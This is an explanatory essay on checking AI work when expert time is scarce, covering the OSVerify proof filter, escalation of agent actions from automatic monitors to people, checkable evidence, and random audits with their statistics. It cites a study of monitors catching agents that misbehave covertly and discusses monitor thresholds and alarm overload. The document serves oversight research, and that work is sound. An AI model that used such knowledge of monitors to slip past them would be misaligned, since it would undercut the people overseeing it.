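In research, valid results may be rare among the candidates, so an expert can spend most of their time reviewing invalid ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a filter built for this situation. It aims to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a set share of the valid ones, such as 5%.

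If a share *v* of candidates is valid, and the filter rejects a share *T* of the invalid ones and *F* of the valid ones, experts review on average

1 + (1 − *v*)(1 − *T*) / (*v*(1 − *F*))

candidates for each valid one they receive. Without a filter, if 2% of candidates are valid, this comes to 50.

OSVerify is based on the idea that it is easier to judge one alleged error than to find an error in a long proof:

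1. A model splits the solution into two parts, and usually splits each part again.
2. It looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in every part, always with the full solution in view.
3. For each alleged error, a model judges 16 times whether it is imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
4. The solution's score is the largest share of "serious" votes that any alleged error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

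The baseline was a vote in which the same model judged the whole solution 16 times. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejected with false rejections limited to 5%. The tests used gpt-oss-120b, a relatively weak model that the researchers chose to simulate problems beyond a model's ability.

| Benchmark | Invalid and valid solutions | Vote | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
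|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 58 and 50 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 163 and 37 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 59 and 35 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

At the rates measured on FirstProof-Eval, if 2% of candidates were valid, experts would do about 34 reviews per valid solution with the vote and 23 with OSVerify. Averaged over the three benchmarks, OSVerify without the extra training left experts 46% fewer invalid solutions than the vote did. With a second model, gpt-5-mini, the average reduction was about 35%.

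These rates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for the results. With 35 valid solutions, a 5% limit allows only one false rejection. In a fairer test, they set the threshold on 100 other valid solutions and applied it to Putnam100. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions (78%) and 2 of the 50 valid ones. The vote, with its threshold set the same way, rejected no invalid ones. But all the valid Putnam100 solutions were official and all the invalid ones came from AI models, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

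With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it checked, and experts confirmed them. It also found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture. The main conclusions of the 11 preprints survived correction, so a filter that discarded every paper with a confirmed mistake would have lost 11 good results. It is better to return the objection to the author, human or AI, and ask for a repair. Experts should also occasionally check a few rejected candidates, because otherwise nobody will notice false rejections.

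### Sending risky cases to people

OSVerify suits a pile of finished solutions. For agents that act continuously, Jarmak recommends *escalation by risk*, in which automatic monitors look at everything and pass selected cases to a person. Each problem goes to the simplest monitor that can handle it:

- Fixed rules catch exact violations, such as writing to a forbidden folder.
- An AI model judges questions of context, such as whether a plan to undo a database change is credible.
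- An AI agent examines whole sequences of actions when no single step shows the problem.
- A person decides the cases that remain.

Kale and colleagues (2025), cited by Jarmak, found that escalating only flagged cases to people detected about 15% more misbehavior than having people oversee everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They tested agents that misbehave covertly, so the gain may differ for ordinary work.

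Even a 1% false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose agents take a million actions, 1,000 of them are bad, and monitors catch 80% of those. Reviewers receive 800 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of the alarms are real. Checking all of them at five minutes each takes roughly 900 hours. A company should calculate the expected number of alarms before it chooses a threshold for raising them.

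The alarm also has to reach someone with the authority to stop the action before it becomes irreversible. Jarmak suggests that each message include the decision, the options, the evidence and the reason the system can't decide by itself, and that the company test the route by sending a real rejection through it. If the agent keeps acting while it waits for an answer, a rejection may come too late.

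### Making a claim easy to challenge

Reviewers can also check more work if each check takes less effort. Suppose an agent changes how a program retries failed requests and claims the new version "prevents overload". The reviewer must either trust the claim or spend an hour reading code. Jarmak would instead show the maximum number of retries, the errors that trigger one, and a test that runs through a failure and a recovery on a simulated clock. The reviewer can then quickly see whether the retries ever stop.

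A longer explanation from the agent doesn't have the same effect. Fok and Weld (2024), whose review of earlier research Jarmak cites, found that explanations rarely helped people and AI do better together than either did alone, unless the explanations helped the person check the answer.

Reviewers may still skip an easy check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that make people think before they accept an AI answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. The 199 participants accepted fewer wrong answers with these designs, but liked the most effective ones least. Companies should therefore probably save these designs for high-risk approvals, and ask reviewers something specific, such as which test shows that outsiders still can't log in. Nearly all of this evidence predates agents that work for hours, as Jarmak acknowledges.

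### Random audits of accepted work

Escalation can't reveal what the monitors miss, because nobody looks at the cases they don't flag. A company can thoroughly check a random sample of accepted outputs to estimate how many bad ones get through.

Suppose an audit of 300 random outputs finds no errors. If 1% of all accepted outputs were bad, the probability of finding none would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%,

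and at any higher error rate it would be lower still. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As a shortcut, *n* clean cases put the rate below about 3/*n*, so 30 cases give 10% and 3,000 give 0.1%. If the audit of 300 finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor catches every error. An auditor who catches only 80% of errors can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.25%, instead of 1%. The result is also an average across all outputs, so if only 3 of the 300 were payment code, the audit shows almost nothing about payment code.

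A company can audit risky types more heavily, as long as it weights the results. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 accepted changes affect payments. An audit of 100 of these finds 2 errors, and an audit of 200 of the other 9,000 finds 1. The estimated overall rate is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.65%,

not the 1% that 3 errors in 300 would suggest.

A new model restarts the count, because the 300 clean cases came from the old model. The new one may make different mistakes, and the verifier may be worse at catching them. If the company audits 30 of the new model's outputs and finds no errors, the limit is 3/30, or 10%, not 3/330. Changing the agent's instructions, its tools, the verifier or the mix of tasks can also restart the count. At half an hour per case, 300 audits take 150 hours, so a company that changes models every two months would spend 900 hours a year to bring its limit back to 1% each time.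 It could reuse old results by assuming that the new model is at least as good, but the audit is supposed to test that assumption.

Audits also show reviewers what ordinary work looks like. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants, warned that people who step in only when automation fails lose the skills they need to do so. Nobody has shown how strongly this applies to reviewing agents.

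### Must a person approve every consequential output?

Nie and colleagues consider expert review essential wherever no reliable automatic check exists. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a reason to expect that people will remain involved. If a task consists of *E* decisions, human effort is

*H* = (*ν* + *c*) × *E*,

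where *ν* is the share of decisions in which the agent can't infer what the person wants, and *c* is the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the work. In a simulation, an agent that inferred 99% of the person's wishes reduced human effort from 1.05 units per decision to 0.06. Twice the task still took twice the effort, and in this model that changes only if the agent can handle the task entirely.

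Liang acknowledges that this result follows from the assumptions. One assumption is that people must inspect at least a fixed share of the output, which isn't true when a machine can check it, as with a formal proof. The pattern also might not hold if the agent learned during the task. A seventeenfold reduction in effort is a large gain, even if the remaining effort grows with the task.

By contrast, Jarmak argues that reviewing everything with a fixed staff leaves less attention for each case, and that a reviewer who sees too little or has no power to refuse is a weak safeguard. Catalini and colleagues also expect experts to resort to sampling as output grows. A random audit avoids Liang's assumption, because 300 cases with no errors put the error rate below 1% whether the agents delivered 10,000 outputs or a million.

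If 1% of outputs are bad, there will be 100 bad outputs in 10,000 and 10,000 in a million. Sampling is enough when a company can find and repair errors at that rate, as with help pages or internal reports. When a single error is intolerable, such as a fatal dose of a drug, every output needs a check before anyone acts on it. An automated check is enough if it covers everything that could go wrong. Otherwise a person has to check, with enough time and evidence to find the error and the authority to reject the output.
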